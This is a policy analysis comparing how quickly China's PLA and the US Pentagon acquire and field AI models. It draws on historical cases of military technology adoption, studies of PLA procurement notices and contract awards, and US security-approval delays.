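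On April 1, 1918, Britain merged the navy's air service with the army's to create the Royal Air Force. Many naval pilots hated the idea. One veteran of the carrier Furious wrote in his journal that the whole service was "fed to the teeth" and that a good many men were resigning, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Tondern Raid Strike Fighter Centennial*. The merger moved most of the people who understood carriers into a service focused mainly on bombing cities and factories. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) notes that promotion there depended on belief in the strategic bomber. Even after Britain set up a Fleet Air Arm in 1924, the Royal Air Force oversaw the design and production of naval aircraft. It also opposed carriers that could hold more planes, because navy planes came out of the same limited budget.

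The officers who stayed in the Royal Navy had a clear idea of what aircraft were for, which was to find the enemy fleet and help battleships aim their guns at it. They were not hostile to aircraft, but Van Tol thinks the clarity of this idea was part of the problem because it left little room for anyone to question it.

The US Navy kept its pilots, and in 1921 it created a Bureau of Aeronautics, which Admiral William Moffett ran until he died in 1933. War games at the Naval War College suggested that in a carrier battle, the side that struck first with more planes in the air would win. In 1925 Moffett sent Captain Reeves, the head of the college's tactics department, to test this on an experimental carrier, the Langley. Reeves worked out how to launch and land more planes, and within about a year the navy considered the ship an operational unit. The navy used results from exercises at sea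 to revise the rules of the games and to design later ships.

Ambitious young officers in the US Navy also had a reason to fly, because the law required the commanders of carriers and naval air stations to be aviators. In Britain, naval officers had better ways to reach senior posts than flying.

Tsukamoto also gives other explanations for Britain's decline. The naval historian Geoffrey Till mainly blames geography. Britain had to prepare for Germany and Italy as well as Japan and feared air raids from the Continent, while the US Navy had to carry its air power across the Pacific. The Washington naval treaty let the United States and Japan convert large warships into carriers, while Britain kept its old carriers. Van Tol blames a lack of money for Britain's failure to replace them. Either way, being first had left the Royal Navy, in his words, "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships."

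The case therefore supports Horowitz's point about organization, but it doesn't separate the effect of organization from that of other factors. The overtaking also took time. According to van Tol, the US Navy did not fully develop the idea of carriers as an independent striking force until 1944.

Horowitz warned in 2018 that the United States could end up like the Royal Navy, inventing a technology that others learn to use better. The Royal Navy lost control of its experts, offered no career to those who remained and had no good way to test new ideas. A military with weaker technology can make the same mistakes. Pressure from politicians and the press helped push the US Navy to adopt carriers, but such pressure may not always be necessary. Japan's navy faced little civilian oversight and still built a strong carrier force, partly because nobody could force it to give up its aircraft. So the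 PLA's lack of outside scrutiny doesn't by itself mean that it will adopt AI slowly.

### Technologies with many uses

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) argues that electricity is a better comparison for AI than the carrier, because a carrier is a single weapon while AI has uses in almost every part of a military. The paper calls AI and electricity general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread into many different uses, and bring their full benefits only when other technologies and working habits change around them. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their plants.

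Ding and Dafoe use the term "general-purpose military transformation" for the effect of a general-purpose technology on armed forces. They expect the effect to be broad, delayed and partly indirect.

Electricity had a wide range of military uses, but few people foresaw them. By the First World War, navies used it for searchlights, wireless, and firing all of a ship's guns from one trigger. Popular writers had expected electric death rays, and even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever."

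Electricity helped militaries indirectly, through factories. Britain had 154 airplanes when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe attribute such surges to cheap, plentiful electricity. AI could similarly help a military by improving factories and speeding up design work at its suppliers, even if soldiers never used AI themselves.

Militaries were slow to adopt radio. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet got wireless in 1900, but the Royal Navy's worldwide network was still patchy in 1914. Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it. Senior officers resisted because radio let people on land give orders to captains, who had previously commanded independently at sea. This episode fits Horowitz's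 theory at least as well as Ding and Dafoe's.

If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. That now looks late for the first stages of adoption, given that about half a million Pentagon staff already use generative AI nearly every day. But early military uses of electricity, such as searchlights, also came quickly. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, judges that AI greatly sped up American airstrikes in Iran without changing the nature of how the United States fights. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that the wait for larger effects may be getting shorter with each new technology. Unlike electricity, AI can also do some of the adapting itself, such as by writing code to connect it to older systems. If the full transformation still takes even ten years, a lead of three or six months in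 models will have little effect on who finishes first.

### Who gains from a general-purpose technology

Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about whether technologies like AI help countries catch up. In 2018, Horowitz described two possible futures. In one, companies lead AI development and military uses stay close to civilian ones, so AI spreads quickly and narrows the gaps between militaries. In the other, the important military uses need specialized research or enormous computing power, and rich countries get further ahead. Ding and Dafoe think even the first future favors countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology, because a military that acquires dynamos still has to electrify its forces.

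The evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia before and during the First World War. The Russian military tried hard to electrify. It paid for research, trained scientists and was a major customer for electrical equipment. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled people, and it relied on imported parts that stopped coming when the war began. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. German forces obtained detailed Russian communications and marching orders, and captured 100,000 men.

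To test whether Russia was simply bad at new technology, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which need a narrower set of skills and depend less on a broad industry. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any in the world. That makes general backwardness a less convincing explanation, though Russia depended on Germany for submarine engines too. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single historical case can support only limited conclusions.

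The same comparison today seems to favor the United States, which has a larger AI industry and far more computing capacity. But Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910, a lag of twenty years, while Chinese AI models trail American ones by months and China's AI industry is the second strongest in the world. The PLA is therefore not in the position the Russian army was in. If Ding and Dafoe are right that a wide base of engineers matters more than star researchers or the most advanced models, the two countries should be compared by their supply of ordinary AI engineers.

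### Does China spread technology well?

Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to the Senate, compared the Chinese and American economies on their ability to make breakthroughs and their ability to spread them. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by the World Intellectual Property Organization, into these two groups. China's average world ranking was 13.8 on innovation, close to the American 11.9. On diffusion, meaning the spread and adoption of technology, China averaged 47.2 and the United States 26.9. Ding calls the gap between China's innovation and diffusion rankings a "diffusion deficit." The United States also has a deficit by this measure, but a smaller one.

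He also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published in a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021. China had 29 and the United States had 159. This low bar suits his purpose because he wants to know how many universities can train competent engineers rather than the best ones.

Company data also suggest that China is behind in adopting technology. In 2018, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing (computers rented over the internet), more than double the Chinese rate. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, cites a 2020 report that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had started projects to use data-based predictions. China's labor ministry has estimated a shortage of five million AI workers. In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding said that the United States is "better positioned"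 to develop the skills needed to spread AI.

Most of the figures in this evidence describe 2018 to 2021, before the current language models existed. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that China trailed by years in language models, and the gap is now about three months by the most recent measurement. His judgment was about innovation, so the change doesn't refute his claim about diffusion, but it shows how quickly assessments of Chinese AI go out of date. Some indicators, such as links between universities and companies, measure conditions that help technology spread rather than how far it has spread.

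The Foreign Policy Research Institute takes nearly the opposite view of China's military. It describes a system that brings commercial techniques, such as autonomy software or language models, into military use through procurement, then spreads them through follow-on contracts and experiments with doctrine. Military-civil fusion aligns universities, laboratories and companies with military needs, and state-directed projects and competitions make the process repeatable.

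This describes how the system should work. The main figures behind it come from CSET's count of contract awards, which shows that the PLA buys AI from many suppliers, but not how many products reach the troops or how long they take to get there. Some of Ding's figures do measure outcomes, but in the wrong sector for this question.

The two views are easier to reconcile because Ding accepts that China spreads some technologies very fast. He told The Wire China that China does well with cheap consumer apps, such as mobile payments, and with technologies like high-speed rail, where the government can order adoption and absorb the cost. He thinks it does worse when thousands of firms must each decide whether an expensive tool is worth buying. The PLA is closer to the high-speed rail case, because it is also a government customer that can do both.

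But high-speed rail has a single purpose that planners know in advance. Ding argues that central governments have trouble with general-purpose technologies because the best uses keep changing and people close to the work usually see them first. If he is right, the PLA should do better with a standard product that headquarters can order for everyone, such as a particular drone or an approved chatbot, than with tools for which each unit has to find its own uses.

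### From the economy to the military

Ding warned the Senate that his testimony applied less to military power than to economic growth. Asked in 2025 about both China's military and its economy, he said it was too early to tell how well either would adopt AI at scale.

Several of the obstacles he lists would matter less to the PLA. A small company in an inland province may not be able to afford industrial software, but the PLA can. Censorship rules make it harder to release a chatbot to the public than to run one on a closed military network. Low use of commercial cloud services also matters less to a military that wants to run models on its own isolated computers.

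China's shortage of engineers probably affects the PLA too, since it recruits from the same population and buys from the same companies. Fiske complained in the 1890s that sailors and officers who became good with electricity left for colleges and electrical firms. Both militaries face the same problem with AI today, but the PLA has fewer engineers to draw on if Ding's counts still hold.

The United States is the clearest case of a military that doesn't automatically share its economy's strengths. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, begins with the Army's fitness test. The Army started work on a replacement in 2013, tried one out in 2017, made it official in 2022 and replaced it with another in 2025. Lack of technology caused none of the delay. He sorts the barriers to military AI into eight groups, and at least half of them, including culture, bureaucracy, politics and oversight, would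 remain even if the models were perfect. He traces much of the problem to decades of American military superiority, as Horowitz's theory would predict. Steckler's main example is autonomous drones, which he considers among the hardest cases, and he expects software to spread more easily.

The Russian and American examples suggest that a weak civilian sector limits how widely a military can adopt a technology, but a strong one does little to guarantee adoption. Ding's evidence is therefore a better reason to doubt that the PLA will adopt AI everywhere than to expect the Pentagon to adopt it quickly.

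### What the delays add up to

The PLA has the better language model in use only if the developer gap plus its own fielding delay is less than the US fielding delay, according to the inequality in the first section. That sum is the PLA's lag behind the frontier, while the Pentagon's lag is its own fielding delay. The table shows the PLA's lag in months for developer gaps of three and six months, which roughly span the recent estimates.

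| PLA fielding delay | PLA lag with a 3-month gap | PLA lag with a 6-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 12 |
| 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 12 | 15 | 18 |

Suppose the Pentagon takes twelve months to field a new model. If Chinese models trail American ones by three months, the PLA will field an equivalent model first as long as it takes less than nine months. If they trail by six months, the PLA has to take less than six. If the PLA takes three months, it will be six months ahead in the first case and three months ahead in the second.

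Suppose the Pentagon takes one month, close to its thirty-day target. Every number in the table is larger than one, so the PLA would be behind in every case. With a three-month gap between American and Chinese models, the PLA would trail the Pentagon by two months even if it installed each Chinese model on the day of release. It could catch up only if a developer gave it models two months before release.

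Cutting the US delay from twelve months to one shifts the comparison by eleven months, while changing the developer gap from six months to three shifts it by three. The Pentagon's speed therefore matters more to this part of the question than the exact size of the American lead. The PLA's actual delay matters as much as the Pentagon's, but outsiders do not know how long it is.

The PLA could benefit from replacing its models more often than the Pentagon does. A model that arrives one month after release and stays in service for a year is thirteen months old by the end. If the frontier moves steadily, its average lag is seven months. A PLA unit that replaced its models every two months would have the same average lag, even if Chinese models trailed the frontier by three months and took another three to reach the unit. Meeting a thirty-day target once a year would therefore not keep the Pentagon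 ahead of such a unit.

The PLA could also be ahead on isolated systems where an American company will not install its closed model. The Pentagon may have to use an American open-weight model on those systems, and the best of these is about six months behind the frontier. If the Pentagon took one month to field it, the Pentagon would be seven months behind. The PLA, using a Chinese model three months behind the frontier, would be ahead if it could field that model in less than four months.

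The formula also measures only how recent a model is when it reaches users, not whether there is enough computing capacity to run it for everyone who needs it. The Pentagon could approve a model within a month and still have too few chips on its secret networks to serve more than a fraction of its staff. The PLA could have the same problem with a model that anyone can download.

Training people to work with a new technology takes longer than installing it. In 1942, some seventy years after its navy began firing guns electrically, Britain set up a corps to maintain its army's electrical and mechanical equipment. By May 1945 the corps had 158,000 people. AI assistants need far less maintenance than that equipment did, but staff officers still have to learn what the software gets wrong.

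Skipping tests would let an office field a newer model sooner, but fewer people might be willing to use it. Steckler expects trust to determine how widely a military uses AI, and he warns that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption.

For some tasks an older model is enough, so being months behind the newest one hardly matters. Maven has relied mainly on computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI than a large language model. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, cited by Steckler, said that computer vision raised the number of targets the US military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000, partly by making the existing system easier for operators to use. The older technology produced the larger proportional gain.

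## How China's military buys AI

Outsiders cannot see how long the PLA takes to field a model. The claim that China's buying system puts AI into units quickly rests largely on the requests for bids and contract awards that PLA offices publish online. Researchers have collected thousands of these documents. They are good evidence that the PLA starts many small AI projects and wants results within months, but they contain little information about what happens to the projects afterwards.

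### From notice to contract

The PLA launched its procurement website in 2005 to promote "integrity, fairness and openness" in military buying. Lewis (2005), in *PLA Procurement Website*, relayed an officer's view that the site would help end "behind-door" corruption. Foreign analysts of Chinese AI rely on this website, which the PLA set up mainly to prevent corruption in its own purchasing.

Many parts of the PLA buy their own AI, including individual units, research laboratories and the procurement departments of whole branches such as the Cyberspace Force. An office may first announce a planned purchase or ask companies to comment on a proposed project. It then issues an open tender or asks suppliers for price quotations. After comparing the bids, it publishes an award notice that names the winner and the strongest other bidders and, in about three cases out of four, gives the price. According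 to CSET's study of award notices, a supplier that does the work well may get further contracts that the public never sees, because the PLA invites only a few companies to bid or chooses one directly.

Many of the military's procurement notices call for domestic technology, McFaul and Bresnick report, but others name American chips. In July 2024, one unit sought ten million core-hours of supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 processors. Probasco and colleagues found that many requests are open only to companies with at least three years in business. They think this rule keeps out potentially innovative newcomers, and they note that wartime Ukraine has no such requirement and that American and NATO programs seek out start-ups.

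Probasco and colleagues add that some contracts have no three-year rule, citing the PLA's requests for models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023. But those requests don't show that anyone waived the rule. DeepSeek's models are available to download, so an older company can bid to install one without DeepSeek bidding at all. The rule probably does less harm in language models than in drones or sensors, where the company with the new idea usually has to sell the product itself.

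### Who wins the work

The oldest of three CSET studies on how the PLA buys AI is useful mainly as history. CSET examined more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. AI accounted for about 1.9 percent of the PLA's public contracts between April and November of that year. The PLA seemed most interested in intelligence analysis, information warfare, predictive maintenance, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies less than ten years old.

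CSET studied 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, which its researchers identified using keyword searches and a language model. They found that 3,789 organizations had bid, more than twice as many as had won. The 2,090 notices that listed prices totaled $535.5 million, far below one percent of China's military spending, and averaged about $256,000 each.

CSET then examined the 338 organizations that had won at least two awards, counting subsidiaries as part of their parent companies. The table's number of awards to state-owned companies is an estimate based on the total value of those awards, their average value and the one-fifth of them that had no published price.

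| Supplier | Organizations | Awards | Disclosed value | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Private firms | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Private firms won the most contracts, but state-owned companies received about 63 percent of the money. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90 awards, the most of any state-owned company. One of its institutes in Nanjing received $5.1 million to build a system that gathers and uses large amounts of data. Eleven of the fifteen suppliers with the most awards were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the arms industry.

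iFlytek Digital won 20 awards, the most of any private firm, including one for a system that processes and translates speech. Its ownership also shows how hard it is to tell which firms are private. CSET counted a company as private if it reported no state ownership. iFlytek Digital split in 2021 from iFlytek, a speech-recognition company with links to the state's Chinese Academy of Sciences, but iFlytek executives still owned the new company.

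Universities did applied work as well as basic research. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has long worked for the military, won 33 awards, including one of about $167,000 for a decision system that combines people and machines. Some universities with few known military ties also won contracts. Beijing University of Technology, which is not listed in an Australian register of Chinese universities with defense links, won a contract for a prototype to help swarms of uncrewed vehicles navigate together.

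CSET found that private firms won 61 percent of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, and state-owned companies won 63 percent. This may mean competition is more open than it used to be. However, the notices list only the three most competitive bids, so they leave out the firms that lost badly. The true success rates are lower for everyone, and could be much lower for small firms.

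### What military-civil fusion adds

Military-civil fusion has its roots in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods, partly to help the civilian economy. Hu Jintao introduced the current policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has used it mainly to bring civilian technology and competition into the defense sector. Chinese officials now use the term less often in public, but CSET judges that their goals have not changed.

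The policy can bring companies money as well as access. Registered military suppliers can get government subsidies, and unadvertised PLA contracts can bring higher margins than civilian sales. Civilian firms that adapt their products for military use can also get tax incentives, according to The Decoder's summary of the *Foreign Affairs* article by the CSET researchers. The House Homeland Security Committee said in its joint report that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing are helping leading Chinese developers of AI models sustain heavy losses. The PLA benefits from this support even if it never deals with a developer, because it can download the finished model.

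The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is an example of how the policy is supposed to work. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute started the company in 2016, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. It later sold the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. CSET describes this as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. So a private product can reach military service in China. But buying a finished aircraft is different from expanding a small AI trial, and the drone's use is little evidence of how much AI it carries.

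It is unclear how much of the private firms' role is due to the policy. CSET counted 73 private suppliers founded from 2015 to 2017, after Xi had begun opening the defense market. But China's civilian technology industry was also growing fast in those years, and many of the older firms seem to have added AI to their products later because it was a promising business.

Private firms seem to be strongest in language models. Cheung and Lau found that such firms had won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA, and suggested that state-owned companies are slower to adapt. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (QOSHE, 2026), an essay by the policy analyst Charles Sun, argues that when everyone can download the same model, companies compete on how quickly they can customize and install it, which favors small technical firms. Sun also argues that American export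 controls have pushed these firms toward Huawei's chips, making them dependent on the Chinese state and eager to prove their loyalty by working for the military.

Sun's main example is Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer company with 266 employees in a coal-mining region. It has clearance for classified work, and Cheung and Lau found that it had sold AI hardware to the PLA and state defense companies in contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi (at least a few million dollars). On February 8, 2026, the Cyberspace Force's procurement department banned it from all military contracts for a year for submitting false documents in a bid. Sun infers that the PLA wants more AI than its suppliers can reliably provide. One case is weak support for a broad conclusion, and false documents in one bid don't show that the company's earlier equipment failed. But the case does show that clearance and large contracts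 don't guarantee that a supplier is dependable. The ban also prevents the PLA from accepting new bids for a year from one of its larger suppliers of AI hardware.

### Small budgets and short deadlines

The most direct evidence that the PLA buys AI quickly comes from its procurement requests. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and an OpenAI model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, and had the model translate them. They read a large subset themselves, focusing on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and checked those translations against the Chinese.

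Some of the requests are ambitious, but others are narrow and mundane. One was for software to score personnel by how many dangerous websites they had registered on, including online gambling and loan services, which might leave a soldier open to blackmail. A small contractor could plausibly build a first version in a few months.

The study's definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes virtual-reality platforms, data collection and factory automation. The requests for network maintenance seldom mentioned AI explicitly. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by technique or task because many of the documents were too vague. They also give no percentages for the three-to-six-month deadlines or the three-year rule, so the study doesn't show whether either is typical of the PLA's AI purchases or only common.

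The deadlines run from when the contract is signed. Probasco and colleagues think the budgets are small because the PLA expects little from any one project, and that this lets it try many ideas and drop the failures cheaply. This is a sensible way to learn about a new technology. But the deadlines show only how soon the PLA wants the work done, and the requests do not record whether contractors met them. A prototype that arrives in three months may also need much longer to pass tests, connect to other systems and reach more than one office.

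One case gives a rough idea of the timing. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. About two months later, in March, a military unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber training system that would work with DeepSeek and other large models, according to McFaul and Bresnick. If the contract took the usual three to six months, the system would have been ready five to eight months after R1's release, not counting the time needed to collect and compare bids. R1 was a little over four months behind the best American models. On these assumptions, the unit would have received that level of capability at least nine to twelve months after Americans first had access to it. The Pentagon would have fallen behind only if it had taken even longer to get the same capability.

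This calculation assumes a deadline that may differ from the contract's actual terms, and it covers only a first installation. An office that already has the servers and software may be able to replace an old model with a new one in days, without a new contract. The PLA could therefore be slow to buy its first AI systems but quick to upgrade them.

### Requests for language models

In November 2026, a joint report by two US House committees drew attention to PLA notices requesting specific commercial AI models. IANS describes five of these notices.

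| Date | What the PLA requested |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use |
| January 2026 | Servers for development work with Qwen and DeepSeek, as part of an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | Comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network without internet access, to develop software and AI agents |
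| July 2, 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen, running locally, to help write and check medical records and assist with clinical decisions |
| July 10, 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber range, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

These notices are all evidence of demand. The May notice is the weakest evidence of a purchase, because the office was still asking for comments on what it should buy. The most warlike notice is for a cyber range, a training environment where personnel practice on computer systems, though skills and software from such a range could be useful in real attacks.

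The cyber range notice also closely resembles the Anhui notice from sixteen months earlier, which used the same two phrases about attack and penetration. If both belong to one project, it was still at the request stage after more than a year, which would be slow. If they come from different units, interest in the idea has spread. The wording might also come from a shared template. The published descriptions of the two notices are too short to show which explanation is right, but we would learn more about the PLA's speed from the answer than from many further requests.

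McFaul and Bresnick also found an August 2025 request from a unit that wanted a DeepSeek-based system to translate, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. They also found requests for DeepSeek models to help command a group of uncrewed vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack."

The number of such requests is uncertain. Reuters counted a dozen PLA tenders mentioning DeepSeek in 2025 and only one mentioning Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Cheung and Lau counted dozens in six months, and Sun, describing their work, wrote of hundreds.

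The House committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. A developer could shorten the PLA's delay by giving the military a model before releasing it to the public, and no procurement notice would show this. The visits alone are not evidence that Zhipu has done so.

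Open-weight models suit the PLA's way of buying as well as its networks. A contractor can bring the weights into an isolated network on a disk, install the model on the PLA's own servers, and connect it to the unit's documents or train it further on military material. The developer does not have to bid, hold a security clearance or know that the PLA is using its model. The buyer can ask for several model families at once, as in the May project, and switch between them, so it does not depend on one company.

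Even with an open-source model such as DeepSeek, the PLA has to buy servers and chips, and someone has to connect the model to useful data and check that it is safe. Some Chinese analysts worry that open-source software could expose code, leak data or let an enemy manipulate the model, according to Cheung and Lau. DeepSeek's supporters have proposed extra checks in response, which would probably slow deployment. If the model runs on an isolated network, someone also has to bring in every update by hand.

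### Whether trials become programs

The PLA's small trials will help it fight only if the successful ones grow into large programs, and the award notices from 2023 and 2024 show little sign of that. CSET counted 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 percent (CSET reports 16). Their total value rose only 12.5 percent, so the average award got slightly smaller. If many trials had been turning into large programs, the average should have risen. About three-quarters of the winners seem to have won only once in the two years.

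But one year is a short time for a trial to grow, and successful projects are the most likely to disappear from public records. A supplier that does well on a public contract may get its next one by invitation, with no public notice. A failed trial and a successful one can therefore leave the same record, a single small award followed by nothing. 100 Trust's hardware contracts hint that some PLA spending on AI has moved beyond the scale of a typical trial, though they don't show whether the PLA is using the servers well.

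State-owned companies probably matter even more than the award notices suggest. The PLA has historically bought major weapons only from them, usually without competition, and the public requests include no major weapons systems. If the PLA is putting AI into missiles, warships and fighter aircraft, most of that work is happening outside the public record, in companies that CSET describes as historically inefficient. How quickly a small firm can install DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence of how quickly that work is moving.

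Most of the PLA's spending on AI seems to leave no public notice. In its study of 2020, CSET estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military, and called this a minimum. The public awards for 2023 and 2024 that gave a price came to about $268 million a year, about a sixth of CSET's estimate. The two studies counted differently and the older estimate is uncertain, but most of the spending would still be missing from public notices if that estimate is even roughly right.

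Sun suggests better measures than the number of contracts, such as repeated awards to the same supplier, hiring in defense-related jobs and verified records of delivery. Analysts may struggle to collect this data because China has restricted foreign access to company registries, court records and academic databases. Probasco and colleagues could not cite the individual requests in their study, partly because the documents are no longer online.

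## How the US military buys and approves AI

The PLA's buying system gives it an advantage only if the American system is slower, which is the fourth premise. The evidence about delays is much better for the American system, because auditors, officials and contractors complain about them in public. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said security approval alone can take up to two years, long enough for a model to go out of date before anyone uses it. The Pentagon's target for new models is thirty days, but the last two chatbots to join its portal took almost seven and almost nine months.

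### From demonstration to lasting program

Suppose a company shows an Army brigade software that combines drone video with radio reports and marks likely targets on a map. The officers want it for the whole Army.

Someone first has to write a requirement, a formal statement of what the military needs. This step is meant to keep units from buying systems that can't share data with each other. It takes time because many offices have a say, and a very detailed requirement can be out of date before any company meets it. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, names overly prescriptive requirements as a persistent cause of delay. AI companies sometimes get around this step. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), some brought products to agencies that had no specific requirement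 for AI.

The Army then needs money from Congress, which wants to know what a program is for before paying for it. The services therefore draft their budgets well over a year before the fiscal year begins. Software that impressed the Army in the autumn of 2026 would be too late for the fiscal 2028 budget, so it would probably not get its own budget line before October 2028. If Congress had not passed a budget by then, temporary funding laws would usually forbid new programs. An office can start a trial sooner with money it already has, but that money may run out before permanent funding arrives.

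Officials normally define what they want, compare offers and negotiate a price, which protects taxpayers and rival bidders. For AI they can also use methods that can be faster: simpler rules for commercial products, an order under an existing government-wide contract, or an "other transaction agreement," a flexible deal outside the usual purchasing regulations. GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon, and found a mix of these methods. The sample is too small to show how long a typical purchase takes. GAO also found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked, so an office buying AI for the first time may repeat another office's mistakes.

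Software programs often run late. In a 2025 audit of 24 of the Pentagon's business IT programs, GAO found that seven had reported schedule delays since January 2023. Those seven programs' delays ranged from 3 to 48 months, with a median of 15. The other 17 programs reported no delay.

Testers have to check that the product works with real users and real data. AI makes this harder because a model can get worse over time, and flaws in its training data may not show up in a short demonstration. Testers would need to try the brigade's targeting software on video from the places and weather in which soldiers would use it, and repeat the tests after major updates.

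If the trial succeeds, the software still needs to become a program of record, which can take years. The Pentagon started the original Project Maven in 2017 and last year raised the contract ceiling for Palantir's Maven system to more than $1 billion. But Harper reports that Feinberg did not tell officials to make the system a program of record until March 2026, with a deadline at the end of September.

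AI that is built into a major weapon can't be fielded until the weapon is. GAO found that the Pentagon's costliest programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and expects the average to rise. This figure covers ships, aircraft and missiles, so it is a poor guide to how long the military takes to field a chatbot or a targeting program. There is no comparable Chinese figure, since the PLA buys its major weapons out of public view.

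### The authority to operate

Software cannot run on a military network until a senior leader, called an authorizing official, accepts the security risk. A federal law makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its data, and the Pentagon passes that duty down to these officials. The rule makes sense because a flaw in military software can let an enemy disrupt a mission or change the data commanders see.

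Nobody knows how long approval usually takes. For *Outpaced*, a CSET study of the process, Carroll (2026) searched public and internal government records and found no official figure for the whole process or any stage of it. Program managers measure the time from the contract award, while authorizing officials measure it from the day they receive a complete application. Stanley's two years is an upper limit. A cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 of its own federal projects found timelines of up to 36 months. Both figures come from people who want a faster process.

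For a company new to the government, much of the approval time seems to pass before the formal process starts. The company or its military sponsor has to find an official who has authority over that kind of system and time to review it, and there is no public directory of these officials. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials. At least one project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, faced a backlog of more than a year.

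The company then has to learn what the official wants. The government's catalog contains more than 1,000 security requirements, of which several hundred apply to most military systems. Many officials care most about a smaller set, which they rarely write down. Some keep their forms on internal websites that outsiders cannot open, and some offices restrict access even to blank templates. Problems with credentials or access to these websites delayed more than half of the cybersecurity firm's 20 projects.

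Authorizing officials also have little reason to hurry. They answer for security breaches but not for delays, and they do not pay for the extra work they demand. The military deliberately keeps security approval separate from purchasing so that cost and schedule don't override security. As a result, no single person is responsible for the delay. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died while fixes for known software problems waited for approval. One person's account is hard to assess, but it shows that slow approval can carry risks of its own.

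One official's approval doesn't bind another. The Pentagon encourages officials to reuse each other's assessments, but officials often can't find existing assessments, and they may want different documents or accept different risks. In Carroll's hypothetical example, the Air Force approves an AI drone swarm, but the Army makes the company start again even though it wants to use the swarm in much the same way. Software that handles raw intelligence may also need a second approval from the intelligence agencies. This matters more for targeting systems than for office chatbots, because targeting systems depend on raw intelligence.

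Later updates are much easier to get approved. A company can build on a platform the government has already approved, and that platform may satisfy more than 80 percent of the security requirements. In 2018 an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run got approval for its whole method of producing software, so it could release updates without seeking permission for each one. Carroll warns that claims of approval in a day or in 90 days nearly always concern programs that have done this groundwork. The Pentagon may therefore be slow to admit new suppliers but quick to approve updates from existing ones, and the same may be true of the PLA.

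### What the reforms changed

Officials have been trying to fix the approval process since about 2013. In 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, called the authorizations "stupid" and "archaic." On April 24 she signed a memo establishing the Software Fast Track, which changes how the department acquires, tests and authorizes secure software (DoD CIO, *Software Fast Track Initiative*, 2025). Third parties would review companies' software, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. A contractor can do that review, but the law still requires a government official to accept the risk.

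In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a wider overhaul of its security rules, meant to replace paper checklists with automation and constant monitoring. Carroll thinks it is too early to judge the results. She expects the overhaul to work best for software that runs in an established cloud service and is unsure how much it will help systems on drones or other field equipment.

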